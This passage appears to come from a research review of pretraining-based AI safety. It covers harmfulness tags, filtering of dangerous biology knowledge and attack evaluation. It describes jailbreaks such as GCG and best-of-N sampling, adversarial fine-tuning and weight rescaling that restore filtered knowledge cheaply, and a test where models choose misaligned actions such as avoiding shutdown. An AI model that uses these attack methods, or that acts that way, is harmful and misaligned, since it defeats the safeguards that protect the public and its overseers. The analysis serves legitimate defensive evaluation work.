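|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Plain requests, after post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
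| Plain requests, after mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the models that received safety data partway through training did better on plain requests than the model trained only on safe text. Under GCG attacks, that advantage was no longer noticeable. This is consistent with plain requests overstating the gain, but Sam and colleagues plot the rates without listing them, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage was lost.

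With the SafeBeam decoding method, the model trained on safety data from the start did best on every fixed test. Under GCG, however, it was significantly easier to break than the two models that received safety data later. A developer who used the fixed tests to choose a training schedule would have chosen the one least resistant to GCG of the three.

Sam and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Using their measurements of the models' internal activity, a simple classifier could best separate safe from harmful text in the model that had seen tagged data from the beginning, yet this didn't protect that model from GCG. Chance may partly explain the result. SafeBeam always gives the same answer to the same request, so repeating a request can't show how much the results would vary between separately trained models.

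The study includes no model pretrained on ordinary, unfiltered data, which is an essential comparison for judging whether safety pretraining helps at all. Its introduction describes the 100% model as having "no safety interventions", but training only on safe text is an intervention, and one that Maini and colleagues had found to be worse than none. Outperforming that model is therefore easier than outperforming one trained on unfiltered data.

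The 100% model is also a poor control for SafeBeam. Its pretraining data contained no tagged text, so the probability it assigns to the tag would be a very weak signal of whether an answer is harmful. The 20% and 60% models may outperform it with SafeBeam simply because they have learned the tag.

The attack was apparently not adapted to SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues searched for strings that made a response more likely to open with one agreeable word, and they describe no attempt to keep the tag's probability low. The low success rates with SafeBeam therefore come from an attack that did not target part of the defense.

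Targeting an agreeable opening also weakens the attack under ordinary decoding, because a model can open agreeably and then decline, particularly if its training data contained many polite refusals. Searching for a longer or more specific opening might have produced higher success rates, and might have affected some models more than others.

The timing results also don't settle whether safety has to be learned early. In the January version of the paper, Sam and colleagues note that models with a later start were trained on fewer tokens of some kinds of safety data. Those models were also trained on safe text before that start, so the experiment doesn't cover a developer who wants to repair a model already trained on 360 billion tokens of unfiltered web text.

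SafeBeam refused harmless requests slightly more often when the safety data came earlier in pretraining, although the answers it did give were more helpful.

### Alignment pretraining

Developers can also use pretraining data to influence how a model behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, about four times the size of the safety-pretrained models.

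Some of the models were trained on extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want. The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned action would always help with many different goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown.

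On questions based on articles, the base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time when trained without the documents and 9% when trained with them. Tice and colleagues had generated an average of 2,815 documents for each of those questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which they had generated none. This suggests that the improvement did not come only from training on the test scenarios. Average performance on standard ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

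The effect persisted after post-training. With an added instruction to behave well, the treated model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the untreated model. The documents also worked when they were introduced very late in pretraining. Without the added instruction, models that saw them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in the final 1%. This is evidence against the idea that safe behavior has to be present from the beginning, at least for this kind of behavior.

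These results still come from a fixed set of questions. Tice and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the answers, but they did not try to persuade the model to choose the misaligned answer, and their main experiments include no jailbreaks. A model that usually predicts good behavior from an AI assistant might resist role-play attacks better, or it might change its answers as soon as a prompt assigns it a different character.

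The improvement persisted after further training on harmless material. But the extra documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The emergent misalignment test is closer to what an attacker with access to the model's weights would do.

Tice and colleagues also tried filtering out text about AI, which reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. This complicates the suggestion from O'Brien and colleagues that filtering works for knowledge but not for general tendencies. However, filtering helped less than adding good examples did, and only on questions with no attacker involved.

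### How closely the attacks fit the defenses

The studies differ in how much effort went into each attack and in whether they included an untreated model for comparison. The table leaves out Tice and colleagues because their main tests had no attacker.

| Attack | Fitted to each model? | Designed around the data method? | Untreated model included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompts (O'Brien and colleagues) | Tuned | No | Yes |
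| GCG, 5 iterations (O'Brien and colleagues) | Yes, but very briefly | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning (O'Brien and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Activation edit (Agnihotri and colleagues) | Yes, with standard settings | No | Yes |
| GCG, 500 steps (Sam and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| GCG with steering (Li and colleagues) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

Most of these are optimized attacks, which compute something new for each model but follow a procedure written for other models. The tuned attacks of O'Brien and colleagues come closest to being adaptive, and their fine-tuning attack trained directly for the behavior the defense was meant to prevent. But they probably used these attacks on models trained on the version of the data that had done worst in the original tests.

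No study in the table combines a long search, the full recipe and a model pretrained on raw data, so nobody can calculate the adaptive gain from safety pretraining. A fair test would run the same attacks on the safety-pretrained model and the raw-data model at several budgets. It would also need attacks other than GCG, because R2D2 resisted GCG but remained vulnerable to PAIR.

The other important missing test is adversarial fine-tuning of the full recipe. Researchers could count how many harmful examples it takes to undo the model's safe behavior. If the full recipe and the raw-data model both lose their safe behavior after the same few dozen steps, the argument that early learning lasts fails for attackers who have the weights. If the full recipe takes many times more fine-tuning to undo, safety pretraining would have an advantage that the mathematics test could only suggest.

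Researchers can run these tests without pretraining anything. Locuslab has published 180 models, according to its *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, and their names indicate that some were trained on raw data, some with partial versions of the recipe and some with delayed starts. Each 600-billion-token pretraining run took Sam and colleagues about a week on 32 high-end processors, while their standard evaluations took less than an hour on one.

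## Filtering dangerous knowledge and the cost of restoring it, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have tested knowledge filtering against adversarial fine-tuning much more thoroughly than safety pretraining. Restoring filtered knowledge usually costs an attacker more than undoing a post-training defense, but in most published tests the computing cost was under $100.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch without text on biology that could help someone cause serious harm. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter has two stages:

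1. A program searches each document for technical terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 15,000 relevant papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. About 92% of pretraining documents passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem too close to the dangerous subject. Its expert-labeled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles.

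The whole process added less than 1% to the compute used for training. A stricter version leaves out the classifier and deletes every document that contains two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. It removes more of the dangerous material but also more harmless biology.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from more carefully selected sources. The filtered models trained on some data more than once to reach that total. O'Brien and colleagues chose the length of training so that the untreated model would reach 50% on WMDP-Bio, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. The models are therefore weaker than other open models of their size.

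### Guessable questions

A model that knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. To correct for such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also built a 1,076-question version that gives the model one answer at a time. The test program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts it for length, and picks the most probable one.

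| Filter | Multiple choice, corrected | Answers shown separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answers were shown separately. On the multiple-choice version, the strictest filter removed only about 40% of the untreated model's advantage over guessing. The filtered models may have kept some relevant knowledge, or clever guessing may still work on the corrected questions. The margin of error on 868 questions is about 3 points, so the results don't show which filter works best.

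Filtering had no clear effect on general knowledge. The filtered models resisted prompts that included example questions and answers better than the untreated model did, but not as well as models with Circuit Breakers, the post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text.

### 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the filtered subject. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack better than models with post-training defenses, which had failed within a few hundred steps in earlier studies.

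The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles. Circuit Breakers quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. This supports the idea that the filter had kept the knowledge out, because training on harmless text can expose suppressed knowledge but can't supply facts missing from both the model and the text.

The collection of papers gave the attacker an advantage, because it included those that experts had used to write the test questions. A real attacker might have to work with less suitable material. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands at little extra cost.

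They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum also covered the test questions and subjects other than biology, and the biology papers came from a public database. For this stand-in subject, an attacker would mainly need to pay someone who knows which papers matter. Truly dangerous material may be much harder to find.

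### Information supplied in the prompt

To test how well filtered models use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit Breakers made models much worse at using the abstract, so the two defenses complement each other.

An attacker can defeat filtering combined with Circuit Breakers by fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract. No other defense that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both attacks together.

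They argue that such an attack offers limited help, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it. This is reasonable when a single abstract answers the question, but less convincing when a capable model can search for many documents and combine them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about the subject to the training data. The models became slightly slower to learn the real facts during an attack, but their initial scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough biology vocabulary from the false texts to guess better.

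### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A long document may contain only a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. A classifier marks the medical tokens, and the developer either masks the loss on them or removes them. Loss masking lets the model read a marked token but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

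Both methods did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability. Rathi and Radford's best-known result is that removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Let *C*_F be the compute used to pretrain the filtered model, and let ℓ be its loss on medical text. Let *C*_U(ℓ) be the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. Then

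$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_F}{C_U(\ell)}$$

The filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

Training compute for models trained this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the largest model used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. The 7,000-fold figure therefore seems to depend on extrapolating to unfiltered models smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained.

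The pretraining measure also doesn't capture how hard a filter is to undo, which Rathi and Radford tested by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared the filters with RMU, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal response to unwanted text. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. Token removal was over 200 times as effective as document filtering by the pretraining measure, but an attacker would need only about nine times as many tokens to undo it.

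When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

### Knowledge and propensity

According to O'Brien and colleagues, filtering worked for biology because the knowledge involved consists of precise facts. They say it may not prevent propensities, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests.

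If this is right, a model should be able to learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. A model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. They suggest that the model only had to notice that a subject was unfamiliar. Recognizing toxicity is harder, because toxic text consists mostly of familiar words.

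Document filtering gave a worse result, with the model refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, even though its developers had also tried to remove knowledge rather than a propensity. The effect of filtering on refusals therefore depends on how developers filter as well as on whether they target knowledge or a propensity.

Filtering can also change a model's propensities, such as toxic language in Korbak and colleagues' models and misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' models. Neither result came from a test with an attacker, so filtering may shift a model's usual behavior without making the model robust to attack.

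For many harmful requests, a model has to be willing to help and know enough to be useful, so withholding the knowledge can prevent harm even if the model complies. But a model that lacks certain facts may still be able to learn them quickly, which several later studies measured.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defense to document filtering. They removed the most medical documents from the corpus, amounting to 20% of its tokens, and then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting the removed documents. If *L*_F is the loss on those documents, η the learning rate and *c* the strength of suppression, a simplified version of that step is

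$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta)$$

The plus sign makes the loss go up instead of down. Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about one billion parameters. The second column shows how much higher each model's loss on medical questions was than the unfiltered model's before the attack.

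| Method | Increase in loss on medical questions | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

Before fine-tuning, RMU seemed to have removed the most medical knowledge. But an attacker could undo RMU with about one-fourteenth as many tokens as it took to undo DETER, so a developer who tested only the unmodified models would have chosen the wrong method.

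An experiment on a smaller model shows the same problem more clearly. Optimizers keep a running record of recent gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and suppression. When they used one record for both, the model's loss on medical text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but the attacker needed almost exactly the same number of tokens. Nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few steps of the attack.

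DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. Restoring the knowledge took 3 times as many tokens at 113 million parameters and 20 times as many at one billion. But Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression for the largest model and pretrained each model only once. The advantage also depends on how long the attack runs. When they continued the attack well past the point of matching the unfiltered model's loss, token filtering did about as well as DETER on medical questions.

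In absolute terms, restoring the knowledge takes very little compute in both cases. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training on 2.09 million tokens would take under a minute on one high-end chip, and filtering alone would delay the attacker by about two seconds.

By this measure, 100,000 tokens undid document filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues still reported resistance after 305 million. Their model was larger and their subject was different, but the difference in what the two studies measured probably matters too. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common terms, but it needs specific facts to answer a technical question. Ratios from the two studies therefore can't be multiplied or ranked.

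### Models of proteins and DNA

Developers also filter the training data of models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, pretrained protein models of five sizes. They removed viral proteins from the training data, and the strictest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others, and the effect grew with model size.

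Fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations each), or $47 to $79 of computing. The fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

Restoring the filtered knowledge took more compute in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Part of the increase, however, arises because larger models take more compute to train on each token. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the compute needed for recovery rose by a factor of 3 to 6, while the compute per token rose by a factor of 4.1, so the larger model may have needed no more data. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the number of tokens needed did clearly increase.

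Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for open-weight bio-foundation models, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They applied it to Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers had excluded certain viruses from its training data, and found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the missing knowledge in some cases. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a 50-step fine-tuning run that took less than an hour on one chip. The run used data from relatives of the excluded viruses, so the attacker did not need the exact material the filter had removed.

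In that test, the attack counted as successful when Evo 2 predicted the excluded sequences about as well as harmless sequences from its training data. The test could not show whether the attacked model matched an unfiltered Evo 2, because none was available. Maiwald and colleagues could make that comparison with their own models because they had pretrained both a filtered and an unfiltered version.

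Wei, Che and colleagues also found useful signals without fine-tuning. On one task, simple predictors built on Evo 2's inner layers did about as well as predictors built on an unfiltered protein model, so Evo 2 must have learned something relevant from the data that remained after filtering. The correlation between its predictions and measured results was still only about 0.2, which Wei, Siegel and Henderson consider far too low for reliable misuse.

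Maiwald and colleagues are more optimistic about controlling data. Their models mostly needed to train on examples from a group of viruses to predict that group well, and did not generalize easily from other groups. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both findings could be correct. A filter works best when a model can learn little about the removed material from the remaining data.

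### Attacks that stop too early

An attacker who has a model's weights decides how long to train it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a test ignores this in *A Few Steps Further*. They applied six defenses against harmful fine-tuning to four open models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests and answers. All six defenses are post-training methods, and several work by simulating a small change to the model or a short attack.

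Zloczower and colleagues continued training for 3,375 steps at three learning rates and measured the results at 21 points along the way. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with a StrongREJECT judge. In all 72 runs with a defense, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by 0.37 on average.

This is a low bar, because it includes one run in which harmfulness rose by only 0.02. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version ended at 0.528, so the defenses had almost no adaptive gain left at that budget.

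Stopping the attacker's training earlier can make a defense look much better. At the same learning rate, Llama 2 with a defense called Vaccine started with a harmfulness score of 0.013 and ended at 0.393. Its scores on general ability tests also rose, so the attacker got a model that was both harmful and useful.

One defense, VAA, held up on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But it had already lowered the model's general ability score from 0.66 to 0.43. Some other attacks also damaged the model while making it more harmful, so a test needs to measure both general ability and harmfulness.

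None of the six defenses is a data filter, and a model that lacks certain facts may take much longer to attack than one trained to refuse. But the attack on the Deep Ignorance models stopped after two passes through the papers. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps, and the attack didn't test whether they would resist 20,000.

### Identical outputs, different resistance

A longer attack isn't the only way to get a different result. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that missing information doesn't guarantee slow learning. A small example makes the point. Suppose *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is also *x*, and a model answers *ax*. With *a* = 0, the model always answers 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its loss is

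$$L(a)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

The gradient at *a* = 0 is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct. The model started with no information about the answer but could learn it in one step. Similarly, a language model that has learned a lot of general biology may be able to learn the missing part quickly.

How fast a model learns also depends on the scale of its weights, which changes the effect of each fine-tuning step. Anyone with the weights can rescale some of them so that the changes cancel out and the outputs stay the same, but fine-tuning may then go faster or slower. Rosati and colleagues tried this on two of the released Deep Ignorance models, training them on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and testing them on the remaining 100.

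| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 225 | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model made it learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it look more resistant than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once testers account for the effect of rescaling.

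That goes further than their evidence. A fair comparison would use the fastest-learning version of each model, but they didn't try to make the unfiltered model learn faster. Even after rescaling, the filtered model remained 6 points behind on new questions, though that difference is uncertain because there were only 100 questions. The runs lasted 293 updates and used three random orderings of the data. Rosati and colleagues themselves limit their conclusion about the released models to these runs and this budget.

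They also used the original benchmark, including the guessable questions. The filtered model's 45.3% is about what a model would get by always choosing the longest answer, so some of what it learned may not have been biology. Still, rescaling takes little compute and leaves the model's answers unchanged, so testers should let the attacker use it.

### Measuring the cost of recovery

Given enough data and training, an attacker can probably teach almost any open model a missing subject. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that every unlearning method it tested eventually gave the knowledge back, which leaves only the question of how fast. Let *Q*_M(*b*) be model *M*'s score on the filtered subject after an attack that costs *b*. With *T* as the treated model and *U* as the untreated one, the cost of recovery is

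$$R=\min\{\,b:\;Q_T(b)\ge Q_U(0)\,\}$$

A pass-or-fail test with budget *B* shows only whether *R* is greater than *B*. Suppose one defense costs $5 to undo and another costs $5 million. Both pass a test with a $1 budget and fail one with a $10 million budget, so we need to know the cost itself to tell which attackers each defense would stop.

The table roughly compares the costs of four of the attacks. Maiwald and colleagues calculated the costs for Deep Ignorance and the protein model. The other two costs are estimates based on their price of $4 an hour for a high-end chip.

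| Attack | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance, 305 million tokens | More resistant than post-training defenses | About $50 |
| DETER, 2.09 million tokens | Predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model | About 4 cents |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Matches an unfiltered model | $47 to $79 |
| Evo 2, 50 steps | Predicts excluded sequences about as well as harmless ones | Under $4 |

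Maiwald and colleagues write that the Deep Ignorance attack recovered the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report only that their models resisted attacks of up to that length. If the models had not fully recovered, $50 is a lower bound on the cost of full recovery.

Almost anyone could afford these amounts, so a defense that multiplies the computing cost by 20 may not stop anyone. Obtaining data and expertise could be a bigger obstacle. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that indirect substitutes for the forgotten examples restored much less knowledge than the examples themselves. Most of the relevant data for the protein models is public, but for other subjects an attacker might need an expert to find or write it. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how much effort this would take.

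Outsiders can't estimate how hard it would be to restore filtered knowledge in most commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data by 2025. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result.

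## Standards for judging a pretraining-based safety claim

A developer who says that new pretraining data made a model safer has to show that the model withstands attacks better than an untreated one, and that the attacks were strong enough to make the comparison informative. The table lists eight requirements, each with a misleading or unusable result that shows why it is needed. "Guidance" marks a requirement similar to one in published advice on testing, such as the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. "Inference" marks a requirement that follows from the result beside it.

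| Requirement | Failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State what the attacker knows, can change and can spend | SafeBeam's low ASRs, which don't apply to someone who downloads the weights and decodes normally | Guidance |
| Give an untreated model the same post-training and attack it as hard | GCG tests of safety pretraining that included no model trained on unfiltered data | Inference |
| Fit an attack to each part of the method | Detectors of altered images that caught ordinary attacks but not attacks aimed at them | Guidance |
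| Report results at several budgets | A GCG attack on a filtered model that stopped after five iterations | Guidance |
| Run the consistency checks from image research | An image defense that did better against an attacker with the weights than against one without them | Guidance |
| Have people attack the model too | An automated search that failed in nearly a third of the scenarios that people broke | Inference |
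| Check the judge against human verdicts | An ASR of 96.0% that fell to 2.7% with a better judge | Guidance |
| Release the models | Published image defenses that other researchers could not run | Inference |

The last requirement responds to a problem found in building AutoAdvExBench, the 2025 collection of image defenses. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the code to work for only 46, mostly because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. Releasing trained weights avoids much of this trouble, and it matters more for language models because few outsiders can afford to repeat the pretraining.

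### The attacker and the comparison model

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) describes its threat model specifically enough for a reader to tell which attackers the results cover. The attacker has the model's weights and sends a single message, but can't write the start of the reply or remove the developer's standing instructions. The message also has to pass a filter that measures how rare its pairs of neighboring tokens are in ordinary text, set so that 99.9% of real text passes. The paper also reports how many computing operations each attack used.

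The most important detail in a claim about pretraining data is whether the attacker has the weights. This determines whether special decoding counts as part of the defense and whether the developer has to test adversarial fine-tuning.

The untreated model needs the same post-training as the treated one because post-training alone can change the ASR by more than most data-centric methods do. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) tested Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, at several stages of its development. An attack that tries ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of HarmBench requests after the first stage of post-training and on 90% after the last, although the pretraining was identical. By comparison, the new data in safety pretraining lowered the ASR measured after mathematics training by 18.8 points according to the text of the safety pretraining paper,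 or 15.8 according to its chart.

The untreated model also has to face attacks as strong as those on the treated one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes a test with three conditions for Progent, a defense that limits which actions an AI agent may take:

- an undefended agent under a standard attack
- an agent with Progent under the same attack
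- an agent with Progent under an attack fitted to it

The fitted attack sensibly targets the one part of Progent that relies on a language model, which updates the list of permitted actions. But computing the adaptive gain requires a fourth condition, in which the undefended agent faces an equally determined attacker. Without it, the difference between the undefended agent's attack success rate under the standard attack and the defended agent's rate under the fitted attack is only a lower bound on the gain, because a stronger attacker could raise the undefended agent's rate further.

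### Matching the test to the training data

Each kind of training data is likely to leave its own gaps, and an attack designed for the method should target them. The table describes such tests in general terms, and only some have appeared in published work on these methods.

| Method | What the attacker should try |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness tags with special decoding | Look for harmful answers that keep the tag improbable; with the weights, turn off the special decoding |
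| "Good" and "bad" markers in the training text | Leave out the good marker, if the attacker controls the whole input |
| Refusal dialogues | Use unfamiliar phrasings, prompts filled with examples of compliance, an answer already begun, and types of harm missing from the dialogues |
| Rewritten harmful text | Ask for an educational treatment, and have the judge look for usable detail |
| Moral lessons, or stories about well-behaved AI | Use role-play and persuasion over several messages |
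| Knowledge filtering | Supply the missing information in the prompt, fine-tune for a long time on the subject, and combine the two |
| Any of these in an open-weight model | Fine-tune on harmful examples and remove internal signals of refusal |

The test for harmfulness tags resembles Boreiko and colleagues' test of their text filter. The filter blocked nearly all the strings from two of the strongest attacks, so a developer who replayed those strings would have concluded that it worked. Boreiko and colleagues then restricted the attacks to replacements that pass the filter. The best attack had succeeded 89% of the time without the filter, averaged over ten models, and the adapted version succeeded 82% of the time with it. An attacker could similarly restrict replacements to those that keep the tag probability low.

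Their first adapted versions of that attack were weaker. They tried several variants, talked to the original attack's designers, and reported only the best result. Developers should expect similar trial and error, and describe their failed attempts.

### How success grows with repeated tries

Suppose an attack on one request succeeds 2% of the time, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

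$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%$$

A benchmark that sends each request once would give an ASR of 2% for a set of such requests.

Tries are not independent if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, as it does with SafeBeam, so sending one prompt a hundred times counts as a single try. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, while a service that suspends suspicious accounts may stop the attacker well before the hundredth try.

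The formula also fails if someone applies it to the average success rate over a set of requests. Suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 2% per try. The ASR after 100 tries per request is 87% if every request has a 2% chance, but 10% if ten requests have a 20% chance and the other 90 never work.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this variation into their predictions. They assume that the success rates of individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a developer has measured the ASR after *n* tries per request, the predicted ASR after a larger number *N* is

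$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The developer estimates α from how often each request succeeded. A small α means that many requests almost never work, so the ASR climbs slowly. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

To test the method, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on two models, with 10,000 tries for each of 159 HarmBench requests. They used 100 tries per request to predict the ASR after 1,000, and were off by 1.7 points on average. A simpler method, which estimates each request's success rate separately, was off by 12.0 points because it gives a 0% success rate to any request that failed 100 times. A request with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of failing all 100 tries, but an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

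The same formula, turned around, gives the number of tries needed to reach a target ASR, τ. Feng and colleagues call this Budget@τ:

$$\mathrm{Budget@}\tau\approx n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR}_n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If the ASR is 60% after 100 tries and α is 0.5, reaching 90% would take about 100 × (0.4/0.1)², or 1,600 tries. In one experiment, an attack that just scrambles letters and capitalization needed 484 tries per request to reach 95% ASR on Llama 3.1 8B. The formula predicted 466 from 200 tries.

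A developer could report Budget@50% for the treated and untreated models. If an attack needed 20 tries to succeed on half of requests against the untreated model and 400 against the treated one, the treatment would have increased the number of tries needed by a factor of 20. A comparison at a single budget can mislead. On GPT-4.1 mini, the scrambling attack did worse than a trained attack model when each had one try, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the scrambling attack had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attack model on 75%.

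Budget@τ suits refusal training better than knowledge filtering. The formula implies that every request will eventually work, which is false if the model lacks the facts and can't infer them. Even for ordinary models, the Beta distribution fitted poorly in three of twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Feng and colleagues suspect this is because too many requests in those combinations almost always failed or almost always succeeded.

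More tries also give the judge more chances to count a harmless answer as a success. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one among 1,000 harmless answers. In the scrambling attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the final ASR was 98% according to the HarmBench judge and 88% according to GPT-4.1 mini. Evaluators should therefore have people check the answers that the judge counted as successes, particularly when a request has only one such answer.

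### Risk-compute curves

The number of tries doesn't show how much computation an attack uses. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, one step of a template attack ran the target model once, while one step of GCG tested 128 candidate prompts and computed a gradient.

They therefore measured attacks in computing operations. Let *R*(λ) be the share of requests that an attack has broken within λ steps, and *C*(λ) the average amount of computing it has used per request by then. A risk-compute curve plots *R* against *C* as λ increases. The compute needed to reach a chosen level of risk τ is

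$$C_{@\tau}=\min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda):R(\lambda)\ge\tau\,\}$$

All three attacks reached a 100% attack success rate on the base version of Tulu 3, but GCG needed over six times as much compute as templates to reach 50%. The final success rate alone would not show this difference.

They also compared Qwen3-4B, an open model, with a version that had extra safety training. This training came after pretraining, but a developer could present results for safety pretraining in the same way. Each arrow in the table runs from the original model to the safety-trained one.

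| Attack | ASR after 10 steps | Trillions of operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
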